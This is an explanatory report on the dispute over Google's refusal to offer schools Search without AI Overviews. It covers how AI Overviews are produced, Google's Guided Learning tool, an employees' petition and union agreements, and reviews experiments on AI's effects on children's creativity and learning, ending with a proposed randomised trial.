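Google set out its wider case a year before the dispute, in *AI and the Future of Learning*. Gomes, Phillips and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can improve education by supporting teachers and fitting lessons to each pupil. They expect human relationships to remain central to teaching, and they concede that AI presents "urgent challenges and unknowns". That concession is hard to reconcile with how little time Google gave districts to prepare in August.

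A Google representative also told Axios that people find AI Overviews helpful. Many probably do. A quick answer helps an adult who wants to know when the pharmacy closes, but it may not help a pupil whose homework is to find something out.

### What Guided Learning does

Google offers Guided Learning in reply to the complaint about shortcuts. Phillips introduced it as a way to foster critical thinking, and *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) compares it to a digital coach.

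Suppose an eleven-year-old has to add 3/4 and 1/6. A chatbot in its usual mode would give her the answer, 11/12. Guided Learning might ask her for a number that both 4 and 6 divide into. If she says 24, it could let her continue, because 24 works, and then ask whether she can simplify 22/24. She would do the arithmetic herself, with help at the point where she might have given up.

A good human tutor does much the same, but most families can't afford one. If the software works as Google describes, it would be most useful to children whose parents can't help them with fractions.

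It would not help a pupil who avoids it. She could type the sum into Google's calculator, which is much older than generative AI and would remain in AI-free search. She could also ask another company's chatbot on her phone.

Guided Learning has also reached Search more slowly than Classroom. The headline of Meltzer's *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* (2026) summarizes Google's promise fairly, but Rojas reports that Google launched the tool worldwide in Classroom and only as a pilot for selected American schools in Search. Google's figure of 150 million Classroom users includes teachers, so Mir's count of pupils was too high.

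*Accept AI or Lose Search?*, by Sunny K S, mentions AI Overviews in only one of the two planned versions of Search, the one without Guided Learning. It is unclear whether the version with Guided Learning would also put a summary above the results. If it did, a pupil who typed in her homework question could read the answer before the tutor had asked her anything.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

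Phillips's main reason for not offering AI-free search was technical. He told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", and TechSpot's *Google says schools that ban AI will also lose search* took this to mean that Google saw no alternative. To judge the claim, it helps to know what happens when a pupil searches. Google keeps many details secret, but it has described the main steps publicly:

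1. **Reading the query.** Software corrects the spelling and works out what the pupil means, for instance that "cells without mitochondria" is about biology and not prisons. For an AI Overview, Google may also run several related searches at once, a technique it calls query fan-out.
2. **Retrieving pages.** Google looks for matching pages in its index, a huge stored catalogue of the web.
3. **Ranking.** Other software scores the pages for relevance and quality and puts them in order.
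4. **Deciding whether to summarise.** Google has told website owners that an AI Overview appears only when its systems expect one to add something to the ordinary results.
5. **Writing.** A version of Gemini composes a few sentences or bullet points from the retrieved material and attaches links to some of the pages.
6. **Placement.** Google puts the summary at the top of the page, above the ranked links.

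An AI Overview depends on the search results underneath it. Those ordinary results need only the first three steps and a page to appear on, so Google can show them without Gemini writing anything.

Phillips is still right in one sense. If "AI" includes the machine learning Google has used to rank pages since 2015 and the language models it has used to interpret queries since 2019, then Google can't remove AI from Search without making it much worse. But in Search, the protesters wanted only AI Overviews and AI Mode switched off, and schools had used it for years with the ranking software and without either feature. Tsai quotes a similar complaint about Gmail from a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who wrote that users can't refuse its generative features without also losing older ones such as the smart inbox.

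Google may have changed the system since it described these steps. It announced in June that "Google Search is now AI Search", according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. If a single Gemini model now interprets the query, chooses the pages and writes the answer, those jobs would be harder to separate than they appear in the list. But Google still shows ranked links below the summary, so its software must produce them.

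### Can Google leave the summary out?

Adding "-ai" to a query is the best-known evidence that the AI summary can be removed, but the method is less reliable than it sounds. The minus sign is an old operator that excludes pages containing a given word, and the missing summary is a side effect. A pupil researching the history of AI would lose most of the pages she needed.

The trick may not always work either. A student who started a Change.org petition in August, *stop google ai overview on school devices* (2026), wrote that adding "-ai" no longer removed the AI Overview and that adding a swear word didn't either. Eng reported in November that "-ai" did work. Google may have changed something in between, or the effect may vary by query or account. The conflicting reports slightly weaken the protesters' argument that Google already produces a page without the summary whenever someone asks.

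Better evidence dates from May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews for the American public and also introduced a "Web" filter that shows only text links. People had to select the filter themselves, but it gave them Google's own results page without an AI summary. Making a page like that the default for a school's accounts would take more work, but it would hardly require Google to dismantle Search.

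Early in 2026, Jim Tyler, director of technology for the schools in Niles, Michigan, published a free browser extension called Hide AI Overview. Rubin writes that it removes the AI summaries and AI Mode from Google's search results but leaves the ordinary results, and that a district can install it on every pupil's account through Google's Admin console. The extension shows that the rest of the page is usable without these features. Because it only filters the page, it doesn't show how easily Google could stop generating the summaries.

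Tyler also warns in the instructions that Google often changes its results page, so each district using such a tool needs someone to keep repairing it. Google could do that job once for everyone.

Even without AI, however, Google search often shows an answer above the other results. This "featured snippet", which Google has used since 2014, is a passage copied from one web page, and a pupil in a hurry can copy it as easily as an AI Overview. Google could reasonably point out that the kind of search its critics are defending gave answers long before Gemini.

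### Technical difficulty and commercial interest

For a company of Google's size, the technical work looks inconvenient rather than hard, and most of it would be upkeep. Google would have to make sure a school version still worked each time it redesigned Search, test it in many languages, and keep new AI features out of it. This would cost money, although Google would save the computing power it now uses to write summaries for pupils who would be using that version.

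Google's commercial motives are less simple than the protesters suggested. According to TechSpot, Google acknowledged on its latest earnings call that chatbot-based search earns less than traditional search, and its parent company's shares then fell by roughly 10%. Quick revenue is therefore an unlikely motive for giving schoolchildren AI Mode. TechSpot thought Google wanted pupils and teachers to use Gemini instead of better-known rivals such as ChatGPT. That would fit the 2020 slide about winning loyalty early.

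Google may also worry about setting a precedent. If it gave schools a switch for AI Overviews, businesses and parents might ask for one too, as might people who already add "-ai" to their searches to avoid the feature. TechRadar has already warned in a headline that the school policy "should worry the rest of us". This motive is a guess, since no Google document about it has come to light, but it would explain why the company might refuse a fairly cheap request from customers it wants to keep.

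In the remarks reporters quoted, Phillips did not explain what would go wrong if a school received the ranked results without the summary. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 9 November, urging him to reverse the policy and giving the company until the end of the month to reply. Google had already told EdSurge, the site that published Rubin's article, that its approach "isn't final" and that it would keep listening to feedback. If AI-free search were impossible, feedback could do little to change the part of the policy that angered people.

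### The employees' petition

Some Google staff supported the protesters' request. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some employees and contractors of Google and its parent company, published a petition called "Let Students Search" on 19 November, eight days after the rallies. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reports that the signers wanted schools to be able to turn off AI features in Search and keep the rest. They addressed the petition to Pichai, Phillips and Elizabeth Hamon Reid, who runs Search and whose engineers would presumably have to build the school version.

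The union argued that the policy contradicts Google's mission of making information "universally accessible and useful". Gomes and colleagues had used the same words a year earlier to explain why Google wanted AI in education. The mission is broad enough to support both arguments, but the union's is stronger here because a school that refuses AI would lose access to a good deal of information.

The petition's other arguments concerned teachers and jobs. Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, said that decisions about AI in a classroom belong to "the educators leading it". Rob Rose, an engineer on the Google Education team, warned that the policy would "erode the trust schools place in Google" and that the people who build and support its products would bear the consequences. The union told management that losing school business could threaten jobs. The signers therefore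 stood to lose from the policy themselves, but this gave them a reason to judge carefully how schools would react.

Carrillo and Schmitz reported more than 550 signatures, and Bloomberg's slightly lower count included contractors. Alphabet has more than 180,000 employees, so fewer than one in 300 signed. Employees take some risk when they publicly criticise a product decision, so many who agreed probably kept quiet, but the petition can't show what most of Google's staff think.

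It also doesn't settle whether AI-free search is technically possible. Koul and Rose are engineers, and they would look foolish if they had asked for something impossible. But in the remarks Young quotes, neither described how AI-free search would work, and their objection was mainly about who should decide.

### Practice with AI

Educators who want AI in schools start from the fact that pupils already use it. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023. In May, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, reversed the decision, writing that pupils would work in a world where understanding generative AI was crucial. When a school blocks chatbots, pupils can still use them at home, but they learn to do so without a teacher, perhaps from a friend who knows how to make a chatbot's essay sound less like a machine wrote it.

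In a guided lesson, a history teacher might have the class ask a chatbot why the Roman Republic fell, then check each claim against the textbook. One pupil might find a date that is wrong by a century. Another might notice that the answer changes when she rewords the question, and the class could work out why. Children are unlikely to do this on their own when they are rushing to finish homework late in the evening.

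This argument is stronger for older pupils. A seventeen-year-old may soon have a job where she uses AI every day, but a seven-year-old is ten years away from that, and the software she practises on now will be long out of date by then. Younger pupils could still learn how AI goes wrong by watching their teacher use it.

Guided practice also requires someone to guide it, and an AI Overview on every search does not provide that. The history teacher could run her lesson with Gemini, which schools will be able to turn on separately, and her pupils could do the rest of their research without AI. Educators who want such lessons have good reason to oppose a full moratorium, but no particular reason to support Google's refusal to offer AI-free search.

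### Pupils with disabilities or little English

A twelve-year-old with dyslexia might be able to explain aloud how a volcano erupts but not write it down. Speech recognition can turn her explanation into text, and a chatbot can then point out that she has put the eruption before the build-up of pressure. The ideas are hers, and her science teacher can see what she knows. When she reads, a chatbot can shorten the sentences in a difficult article so that she doesn't have to read a book for six-year-olds instead.

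American law gives this argument some force. Federal law requires the people who write an education plan for a pupil with a disability to consider whether the pupil needs assistive technology. A ban with no exceptions could interfere with meeting that requirement. New York and the campaigners in Chicago seem to have recognised the problem, since each made an exception for disability.

Pupils who are learning English have a similar claim. A boy who arrived from Ecuador in September may have already studied the water cycle in Spanish but be unable to follow an English worksheet about it. A chatbot can explain the worksheet in Spanish and answer his questions, so he doesn't fall behind in science while he learns English. Translation software can do part of this. A teacher might worry that he will never struggle through an English paragraph if he doesn't have to, and she would need to decide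 when to take the help away.

An exemption for these pupils answers most of this argument, but it can single them out. If only three children in a class have a chatbot, everyone can guess why. Some educators would rather give the same tools to the whole class, just as a ramp at the front door serves parents with pushchairs as well as people in wheelchairs. The comparison has limits, because the protesters fear that AI, unlike a ramp, weakens the skills of children who don't need the help.

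Offering AI-free search need not take AI Overviews away from the pupils who use them. Google's Admin console lets a district turn services on for some groups of accounts and off for others. If Google offered a switch for AI Overviews, a school could leave them on for the boy from Ecuador and turn them off for his classmates.

### Do bans widen gaps?

Educators also argue that restrictions hurt poorer pupils most. A child with her own laptop, a paid chatbot subscription and a parent who uses AI at work will learn to use it whatever her school decides, but a child whose only computer is a school Chromebook may not, particularly in Los Angeles, where the moratorium covers district devices.

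Free chatbots make unequal access to AI less of a problem, since most American teenagers have a smartphone. They help less with the difference in knowledge between families, because a parent who has never used a chatbot can't warn her daughter that chatbots invent sources. A school could narrow that gap with a few good lessons, and a ban that rules out those lessons would take away that chance.

If AI helps pupils learn, a school ban widens the gap between richer and poorer children, because richer children can still use it at home. If AI mostly helps pupils avoid work, the ban protects those who don't have it at home, and richer children with subscriptions may learn less. Research on AI and learning is needed to settle which is true. The answer is probably a mixture, because a child with an attentive parent is more likely to use AI for explanations, and a child working alone is more likely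 to copy the answer.

Patricia Burch, an education professor at the University of Southern California, told Rubin that the argument about switches comes too late, because the important decisions happen when companies design their products and districts negotiate contracts. A district that wants AI for some pupils and not others has its best chance of getting that arrangement before it signs a contract.

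### The unions' agreement with Anthropic

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), have tried to influence AI companies through negotiation. The AFT called their agreement with Anthropic, announced on the morning of the rallies, "binding" on both safety and privacy. Such an agreement is attractive to teachers who expect AI to stay, because a company can change its own privacy policy whenever it likes, but unions can enforce a binding agreement.

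The unions already had ties to the industry. In July 2025 they announced a $23 million training academy for teachers, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy can help teachers judge products, but a union that takes a company's money will find it harder to persuade sceptical members that it is negotiating independently.

Class Struggle Education Workers, a left-wing group of school and university staff, objected to the whole approach on its placard at the New York rally. Pak complained more narrowly that AFT president Randi Weingarten had praised Anthropic for joining the privacy standards without mentioning AI's other harms.

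Pak's complaint is the stronger one. Privacy standards don't address the protesters' worries about imagination or research skills, because a company could protect every pupil's data and still sell a chatbot that writes their essays. The group's own objection depends on whether the unions could keep AI out by refusing to negotiate. They might have some chance in New York, where the mayor has paused pupils' use of AI in the lower grades. But if a district's board has already bought the software, a refusal would leave teachers using it on terms the company wrote.

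The agreement also binds only Anthropic, so it gave teachers no new power over Google. New York State United Teachers, the UFT's state union, had condemned Google's Search policy a week earlier. A union can consistently make an agreement with one AI company and condemn another's policy if it mainly wants a say in the terms. The parents outside Google's office wanted less AI in their children's schools, which the agreement did not provide.

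## What research shows about AI, creativity and learning

Whether those parents are right to want less AI depends partly on two factual claims. Hardly anyone has directly tested the first, that AI erodes children's creativity, because researchers have mostly judged what people make with AI rather than what children can invent without it after months of use. The second, that no evidence shows AI helps children learn, is too strong, but the good evidence is mixed and almost none of it comes from primary schools.

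### Experiments with children

In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), Fan, Ma and colleagues describe the experiment closest to the case of the ten-year-old and her underground creature. They asked 40 children aged 7 to 12 at a Chinese elementary school to make up two illustrated stories each, one on paper and one with StoryPrompt, a program the team had designed. For each paragraph, StoryPrompt suggests eight words, four closely related to what the child has already written and four less closely related. If her story has a princess reading in a garden, the suggestions might include "crown" or "moonlight". The child then writes or dictates the paragraph herself, and the program illustrates it.

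Five experts scored the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved AI. Of the 38 children who finished a story both on paper and with AI, 27 did better with AI and 11 did worse. The third of the children who scored lowest on paper gained an average of 0.8 points with AI, and 1.3 points on creativity alone. The strongest third lost 0.3 points. Their AI stories were about as creative as their paper ones, but the plots were less coherent.

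Part of this pattern may be chance. A child who has a bad day with the paper ends up in the lowest third, and would probably do better on any second story. Fan and colleagues checked for this in several ways and the pattern held, but they concede they can't rule out chance without a separate test beforehand.

A larger problem for testing the protesters' claim is that the researchers assessed the children's stories but not whether the children had become better storytellers. A child who writes a better story with prompts may be learning how to tell one or may just be relying on the prompts. The researchers didn't check by asking the children to write another story without them. StoryPrompt also leaves the writing to the child, so the argument about finished answers applies least to this kind of AI.

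There are few other studies of children, and most are small. Niu, Liu and colleagues searched for research on generative AI and creativity, mainly among children aged 6 to 15, and found 22 primary studies (*The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking*, 2026). Many had no comparison group. The table lists five that did.

| Pupils | Task with AI | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
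| 62 fourth-graders, Türkiye | Creative writing with feedback from ChatGPT, guided by a teacher | Pupils without ChatGPT | Better writing, more confidence |
| 58 older primary pupils, Indonesia | Planning, drafting and revising stories | A control group | More original, more coherent stories |
| 120 middle school pupils, Indonesia | Digital stories with AI scripts and images | Ordinary digital tools | More original stories and better images |
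| 117 middle school pupils, South Korea | Ten design lessons using AI | A control group | Better creative problem-solving |
| 15 children aged about six, Israel | Five-minute creative conversations with ChatGPT | Conversations with a person | Less creative answers, less activity in brain networks for attention and control |

Four of the five studies favour AI, which counts against the claim that it plainly harms children's creativity. But the researchers in those four did not assign pupils at random, so the classes may have differed from the start. In the larger Indonesian study, the AI supplied some of the material that the researchers scored. Niu and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and they warn that researchers tend to publish good results more readily than bad ones.

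The Israeli study is the one a protester would cite, but it is very small and compared a chatbot with a person. A six-year-old talking to an adult gets smiles, surprise and follow-up questions. The result is a reason to prefer a teacher to a chatbot, but the study did not test whether children would do better alone with a pencil than with a chatbot.

In a South Korean study of 15-year-olds, pupils who did well on creative problems kept questioning and refining what ChatGPT gave them, while weaker pupils tended to accept its first answer. If younger children behave like the weaker teenagers, they will get less practice from the same software. But the study can't show that accepting first answers made anyone weaker, since the weaker pupils may have done it because they were already struggling.

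None of the 22 studies seems to have followed children who used AI for a school year and then compared their unaided work with that of children who had not used it. One of the longer projects consisted of six workshops over four months, with twelve children and no comparison group.

### Adults after the AI is gone

Researchers have come closer to the right test with adults. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre, in two-minute rounds. For the first three rounds, one group saw seven ideas from an AI model, another saw seven AI-written strategies for coming up with ideas, and a third worked alone. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without help.

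The people who had seen strategies now came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who had worked alone throughout, and each person's ideas were more like one another. The people who had seen ready-made ideas did about as well as those who had worked alone.

A second experiment gave 640 people word puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had received AI hints in earlier rounds later scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had received no help. People who had been given the answers did not score significantly lower than the group with no help.

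These results are awkward for both sides. The protesters blame finished answers, which did no detectable harm here, while Google's remedy is guidance, which did. But the guidance was a fixed block of text that people had to read against the clock, unlike a tutor who responds to what a pupil says, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may have tired people out. Each experiment also lasted only ten or twelve minutes and tested adults with decades of practice in using their imagination, so the results can't show whether prolonged use would weaken a child's.

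*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) covers a longer period. Over a week, 61 college students did creative tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users were more creative for the five days they had it. When they worked without it on the seventh day, and again about a month later, their creativity returned to its starting level. That is not a decline, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes AI as limiting people's creative ability in the long run. The result is mild evidence against the claim that AI erodes creativity, at least over a month and at college age.

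The students' ideas did stay more alike when they no longer had ChatGPT, and other studies have found a similar loss of variety. In the best-known study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 adults wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially those by writers who were not very creative on their own. But the AI-assisted stories were more alike than the unassisted ones. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI were slightly more creative than people working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average person ahead of about 61% of those without AI. The variety of their ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations, a large drop.

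The best-supported worry about AI and creativity is that using AI narrows the range of ideas in a group. If thirty ten-year-olds all ask the same chatbot for an underground creature, their teacher may get thirty competent but similar creatures. The children would then have fewer strange ideas to borrow from each other, though each child's own imagination might be as strong as ever.

### Mathematics with a chatbot

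The evidence on learning is better than the evidence on creativity, partly because a mathematics test is easier to mark than creative work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known school experiment, conducted in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades of a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. In each session, pupils practised a topic and then took a test on it without AI.

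Some classes practised with their usual materials. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' guidance without giving the answer. The figures in the table come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual materials | Baseline | Baseline |
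| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No different |

The 17% is relative, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 marks, those who had practised with GPT Base would average about 50. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking it for answers instead of solving the problems themselves.

This study is the strongest evidence for the protesters' reasoning about finished answers, although it concerns algebra rather than imagination. It is also less encouraging for Google than it looks, because pupils with GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as their classmates but learned no more from them. The age of the software makes the harm harder to interpret. In 2023 the unrestricted chatbot got about half the problems wrong, and some pupils may have learned its mistakes. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes, but pupils would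 also have less reason to check its work.

### What the Stanford review found

Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a wider review for Stanford University in November 2026. They collected 1,686 papers on AI in education and judged that only 52 could credibly test cause and effect. Many of the others set out instead to describe how pupils use AI or to review other people's work. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 used an experimental or similar design, and 32 of those met the standard.

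Forty-two of the 52 papers are about AI that students use themselves. Going by the review's tables, about 17 of these involve school pupils, and the rest involve university students or other adults. None focuses on children below sixth grade, and the youngest pupils in any of them are fifth-graders, in a study of an online mathematics program that runs up to college level. New York's pause covers preschool to eighth grade, so neither the city nor its critics have this kind of evidence for most of the children affected.

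A trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone found some evidence that Gemini had improved learning, although the organisers of the New York rally said they saw none. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons for seventh- and eighth-graders. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. But Google helped to run the trial, and the new lessons also included pair work and class discussions, which might have raised scores on their own.

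In the largest American experiment in the review, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave some of 6,997 pupils in grades six to eight an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations inside a mathematics program. The tutor slowed them down, so they answered fewer questions, and overall they did no better on a later test than pupils without it. The tool was not Google's, but the pupils were the same age as those affected by New York's policy and much more like them than the pupils in Sierra Leone were.

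Older pupils' results varied with the activity. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The groups that took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than the group that used only the chatbot, though pupils preferred the chatbot. In Taiwan, 90 tenth-graders did science-style inquiry tasks. Those who used a version of ChatGPT that asks questions argued and reasoned better than classmates who got feedback from each other or had no extra help.

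Shortcuts also seem to do harm outside experiments. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics program before and after ChatGPT came out. They compared problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot with graph problems, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of answering that kind correctly fell by about a quarter relative to the graph problems. The study can't prove who used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason why results would worsen only on the problems that were easy to paste.

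Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce their work, and that neither use helps reliably. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that were more positive, mostly finding moderate to large benefits. One likely reason for the difference is that pupils' work often looks better while they still have the AI. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a finding by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that such gains often disappear or reverse when pupils no longer have the AI.

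Whether critics are right that there is no evidence of benefit depends a good deal on how they word the claim. The New York organisers' version is wrong. Mayor Mamdani said that the only favourable research he had seen on younger pupils came from companies that stood to profit. That is hard to fault, since the clearest success with younger pupils is a trial that Google helped to run. The artists said that no independent study had shown a lasting benefit, and the word "lasting" makes their claim correct. Independent studies have shown benefits, but the follow-ups that found gains came within about a week. Evidence of lasting harm is nearly as scarce. The review includes one study of 85 Brazilian business students, in which those who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT knew less about the subject 45 days later than the rest.

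### The Brookings report

Several of the campaigns cited the Brookings report's conclusion that AI's risks currently outweigh its benefits. According to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), the Brookings researchers held interviews and focus groups with pupils, parents, educators and technology experts in 50 countries and reviewed hundreds of articles. They called the result a "premortem", an attempt to work out how something could go wrong before it does.

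Interviews can show what people have noticed and what they fear, but they are a poor way to measure an effect. A teacher who says her pupils have stopped thinking for themselves may be right, but she has no otherwise identical class without chatbots to compare them with. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praised the report's breadth but found that it "does not systematically weigh evidence". The National Education Policy Center, which published his review, had also published a call for a pause on AI in schools in 2024, so enthusiasm for the technology can't explain the criticism.

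The report's conclusion is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement, though a school board could reasonably give it some weight. The researchers also called the damage so far "fixable", which supports the case for a pause more than the case for a permanent ban.

### The essay-writing study

In a well-known 2025 study of AI and thinking, Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 55 adults, mostly students and university staff, to write essays. Participants used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while caps recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. Walker and colleagues report that 83% of them could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

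With about 18 people in each group, those percentages come to roughly 15 people against 2. That difference is still large but unsurprising, since people seldom remember sentences they didn't write. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because doing less mental work isn't necessarily damaging. Using a calculator, for example, presumably takes less mental work than doing long division.

Critics have also questioned the small sample, the analysis of the recordings and the study's last session, which had only 18 participants. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools could use it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connections, which the researchers took as a sign of lingering effects. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, replied that the other group had far more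 practice writing unaided because they had already written three essays that way.

The study included no children and did not show that ChatGPT damages the brain. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools, a result that has had less attention but is the most useful one for the dispute over Search.

### Which task the pupil hands over

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, helps explain why the results vary so much. Learning takes certain kinds of effort, such as recalling a fact, choosing a method or finding words for an idea, and students lose that practice when a tool does the work for them. A tool that does other work, such as a calculator in a physics lesson, can free up time for that practice.

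Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, turn this idea into a simple economic model. A student divides her effort between research and writing, and learns from both. If AI tutors her, each minute of research teaches her more. If AI writes her essay, its quality no longer depends on her work, so she puts less effort into both activities and learns less. Overall, AI can increase or reduce her learning, depending on which use has the stronger effect.

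In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a subject such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Neither test allowed AI. Most of the AI users mainly asked for explanations. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote on their own a week later.

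That last finding fits the model, but it is based on only about seven students. About 70% of the students who could use AI did so, and 9% of those users mainly had it write for them. These students also chose to use it that way, and they may have been less interested in gene editing to begin with.

### From chatbots to AI Overviews

An AI Overview picks out the main points from several web pages for the reader, which is a different task from those these chatbots took over. A result about teenagers who asked for answers to mathematics problems may therefore not apply to the AI summaries in Search.

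Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, both professors of marketing, tested that task with adults in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. People learned about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read the summary gained shallower knowledge. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025), 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found the summary group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

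One experiment is closer to the protesters' demand than the rest of the research. Melumad explains in *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search* that all the participants used Google, but some learned from AI Overviews and others from the standard results. The AI Overviews again led to shallower knowledge. However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants were paid and had no personal stake in giving good advice. A pupil preparing for a test might read more carefully or open more links.

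Other research has found that summaries can help. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which people given an AI-written summary or diagram along with a video did better on an immediate test than people given only the video. The two findings are compatible, because the people in that experiment still had the video to learn from. A summary can help people who also study the material, even if it can hurt those who read it in place of the material.

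Adults often seem to read Google's AI summary instead of opening the search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied a month of web browsing by 900 Americans. Participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. But Google tends to show a summary when a short answer will do, so some of these people would not have clicked anyway.

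No published experiment appears to have tested AI Overviews with schoolchildren. The closest studies tested adults. In one, 91 German university students researched a scientific question for 20 minutes. Those who used ChatGPT found the task easier but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations than those who used Google. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Frommholz (2026) added summaries to a social science search engine and tested it with 30 people. They slightly preferred the version with summaries, but the difference could be due to chance, and the study did not measure what they learned.

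It is hard to guess how a twelve-year-old would differ from these adults. She reads more slowly and might give up on a page of links that an adult would get through, in which case she would learn more from the summary. But she also knows less, so she is less likely to notice what a summary has left out.

### What remains untested

Researchers have shown that an unrestricted chatbot can leave teenagers worse at the mathematics they practised with it, that adults who use AI for ideas produce more similar ones, and that adults can learn less from AI summaries than from links. However, some lessons built around AI have raised pupils' scores.

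A child who regularly lets a chatbot invent things for her could plausibly become worse at inventing, because something similar happened with mathematics. But creativity may work differently, since a child who reads about a chatbot's strange creature may borrow part of it for her own, while a pupil who copies an equation gets nothing she can use on the next one. Researchers have not tested whether the loss of practice outweighs the gain in ideas for children, or whether seven-year-olds are more at risk than sixteen-year-olds.

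### A trial that would settle it

A good trial would let children use AI long enough for any effect to show, then take it away. Researchers could recruit third-grade and eighth-grade classes and give each class one creative assignment a week for a school year, such as a comic, a story or an invention. They would randomly assign whole classes to three groups, because children in the same room would share the software. One group would use no AI. A second would have a chatbot that only asked questions and offered prompts, and a third would have an ordinary chatbot that produced finished work if a child asked.

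Every child would write and draw something without help before the trial, then again on new subjects at the end of the year and six months after that. Judges who didn't know which group each child was in would score the work for originality and coherence, and a separate measure would track how similar the children's ideas had become. Drawings matter because most existing experiments with adults used only words.

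The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 390 children in each if they could assign them one by one:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

But classmates tend to resemble each other, so researchers learn less from 25 children in one class than from 25 in different schools. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, researchers need 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, times as many children, which is about 1,330 children, or 54 classes, in each group. Three groups at two ages would need 324 classes and about 8,100 children, not many more than took part in the American mathematics experiment.

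Children's use of AI at home would be the biggest difficulty. If half of the group without AI used chatbots in the evenings, the groups would become more alike and the trial might miss a real effect. Researchers could ask families to record their children's AI use, but they couldn't enforce a ban. Parents might also object to an experiment that gives children software suspected of harming them. A district that already lets pupils use AI could avoid most of that objection by choosing at random which classes go without.

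If the classes with the ordinary chatbot did worse on their unaided work than the classes with no AI, the protesters would be right that getting finished answers from AI harms students' own work. If the third-graders lost more than the eighth-graders, the protesters would also be right that younger children are more vulnerable, but the case for including high schools in a moratorium would look weaker. If the classes with the question-asking chatbot also fell behind, Google could no longer present AI that guides students as the solution. If all the groups did equally well, it would be hard to maintain that AI erodes children's creativity in general, though it might still have harmed a few children or have effects that take longer than a year to appear.

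AI Overviews would need a separate trial, which would be cheaper because it would require no new lessons. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a similar experiment on *The Washington Post*'s website. The newspaper randomly showed some readers an AI answer above their search results and others only the results, and collected data on 37,561 people. Google or a school district could likewise randomly choose which schools' pupils see the summaries, and then set every pupil a research task without them.

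## Whether Google's AI search is accurate and safe for pupils

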